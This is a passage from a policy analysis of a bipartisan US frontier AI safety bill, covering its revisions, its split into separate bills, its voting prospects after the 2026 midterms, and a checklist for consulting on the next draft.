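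Bullock's other two requests had different results. The July bill partly addresses his complaint about audits by setting deadlines for answering a verifier's findings. Given Trahan's earlier signal, it is fairly likely that Bullock's complaint, or similar ones from others, contributed to this change.

The sponsors dropped the whistleblower section, the opposite of what he had asked for, probably because of committee jurisdiction. Trahan's office described the July bill as an update of the draft's Commerce-related parts. The June whistleblower section relied on the Labor Department, and Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill was already before another committee.

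The shorter reporting deadline matches the one in the New York and Illinois laws, so the sponsors could have copied it without anyone suggesting it in a comment. The spending test may come partly from Ball and Ramakrishnan's 2025 proposal, but no public evidence shows that it does. The Center for Data Innovation, which did comment in June, asked for a definition based on capabilities, but the sponsors didn't adopt one.

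Events explain the July bill's emergency orders better than comments on the draft do. On June 12, eight days after the draft came out, the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Bullock criticized the government for improvising with powers that Congress hadn't designed for AI, and for giving the company no due process. The bill creates a power designed for this purpose, with notice, hearings and time limits, which would answer that criticism well.

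Rep. Erin Houchin instead linked the July bill to the Hugging Face break-in when she cosponsored it, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The break-in was a good argument for the emergency section but probably came too late to explain it. The file name of the office's official summary is dated July 21, the day OpenAI acknowledged its models' role, and the summary already describes the orders in detail, so the sponsors had almost certainly written most of the section by then.

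The unions and Americans for Responsible Innovation had wanted the November floor since before the June draft, but it did not appear in July, so their request alone does not explain it. After Democrats won both chambers on November 3, Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much to get a bill through the House, and she released her outline 16 days later. The new duties on self-improving AI also resemble proposals from other Democrats. For example, a framework from Cantwell would require developers to report unsafe recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring.

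The July revision won over some critics. Bullock, who had opposed the draft as written, called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". *ICYMI*, from Lori Trahan's office, says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft, described the revision as the best proposal so far. Both had objected mostly to particular provisions, and revising a bill to satisfy such critics is easier than satisfying those who object to preemption itself.

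### Splitting the package

As a single bill, the June draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, according to Saxena. The sponsors instead split it into 11 bills and sent each to the committee that handles its subject. The FRONTIER Act needed only two committees, and both sponsors serve on the main one, Energy and Commerce.

A rough calculation shows why this was attractive. If each committee independently has an 80% chance of finishing its work in time, all eight would finish about 17% of the time (0.8^8), while two would finish 64% of the time. The real chances aren't independent, because the Speaker can set deadlines for committees or bring a bill to the floor without them. But Speakers do that mostly for bills the leadership wants, and Bullock noted that neither sponsor seemed to have the backing of their party's leaders.

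Splitting the draft into 11 bills didn't make it move quickly. Saxena reported that none of them had reached the House floor by September 17, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

The case for one package is that it lets people with different priorities trade. In an imaginary chamber of 100 members, 35 want preemption badly enough to accept audits, 35 want audits badly enough to accept preemption, and 30 oppose both. Separate bills would each get 35 votes, while a combined bill would get 70. The trade has to be in one text because neither group can be sure the other will keep its promise after getting what it wants. Trahan made a similar point when she told Hendrix that preemption without a meaningful federal standard would be a moratorium, and that she wouldn't support one.

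A package can also lose votes. If 60 members support better job data and a preemption clause drives 15 of them away, a popular bill fails. Opponents of the June draft made this argument. The coalition letter in Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026) accepted that the workforce training, technical standards and transparency rules were worthwhile, but argued that Congress could pass them on their own. It described state preemption as the main part of the proposal and the rest as "wrapping".

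That is convincing for the training grants, which have nothing to do with state AI laws, but less so for the transparency rules. Republicans could have passed those rules without preemption at any time in 2025 or 2026 and didn't, so they may have supported them only in exchange for preemption. Bullock writes that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan.

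Preemption isn't guaranteed to pass as part of a large package either. The annual defense bill is about as close as Congress gets to must-pass legislation, but Demand Progress points out that Congress removed a similar clause from it after protests from state legislators, attorneys general and the public.

The June package was also poorly balanced. Its preemption clause threatened some state child safety laws, but the package had no child safety section of its own. IAPP called the draft "a grab bag, not an omnibus" and noted that Energy and Commerce was already considering protections for children in other bills. The package also left out copyright, which the White House wanted Congress to address. Bullock thought it made little political sense to displace laws that powerful groups cared about without giving those groups anything in return.

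A drafter could combine the two approaches by letting each committee approve its part and joining the parts before the floor vote. This would keep the trade while letting each committee work on the subject it knows. Obernolte had this process in mind when he suggested a combined bill for December, but the timing was the problem because the frontier bill had not yet had a hearing.

### Where the bill stands

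The House record shows no action on the July bill after its referral, although Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. In September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards, but the bill did not advance. By November 18 it had 11 cosponsors, according to Crowell & Moring, up from five at introduction if Trahan is included. With less than a month left in this Congress, the bill is very unlikely to pass before it lapses.

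Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), WilmerHale expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, but that doesn't necessarily help this bill. In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal. The leaders of the Democratic commission that rejected the June draft will be in the majority. So will Rep.-elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53 as a state senator and presumably doesn't want Congress to displace it.

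Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the rewrite by December 1. His hesitation isn't surprising, because a floor would remove most of the preemption he spent months trying to get. Without him, she could offer Democrats a bill that protects stronger state laws, and Democrats could pass it in the House on their own.

Winning over the Senate and the President will be harder. Even if every Democrat supported the bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone voted, including at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. In June, Jung (2026) argued in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that preempting state laws would require a bipartisan compromise. Passing a strong safety law without preemption will probably require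 one too.

Trahan would therefore do better to keep Obernolte, or find another Republican with a similar reputation on AI. The two could perhaps agree on one-to-one preemption. The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has two Democratic co-chairs, one Republican co-chair and more than two dozen members, would be a sensible place to look for support.

Committee rivalry could slow the bill again. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. A select panel could examine the whole subject at once, but such panels usually can't send bills to the floor, so Trahan would still need the regular committees.

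### A checklist for the next draft

If Trahan publishes the text of her rewrite before introducing it, she could run a better consultation than the one in June. The same list would help an outsider judge it:

- **Dates:** Announce a deadline for comments, an address to send them to, and the earliest date for introducing the bill.
- **Access:** Release the text to everyone at once and name the organizations that saw earlier versions.
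- **Questions:** Ask about specific choices, such as whether a company's revenue should matter if its AI spending is high.
- **Publication:** Post the comments, leaving out details that would help an attacker.
- **Reasons:** Publish a marked-up comparison of the versions and explain each major change, including any that no public comment requested.
- **New powers:** Allow at least two more weeks of comments after adding anything as important as the emergency orders.
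- **Decision-makers:** Find out what the committee chairs, party leaders and likely Senate sponsors need before making concessions to anyone else.
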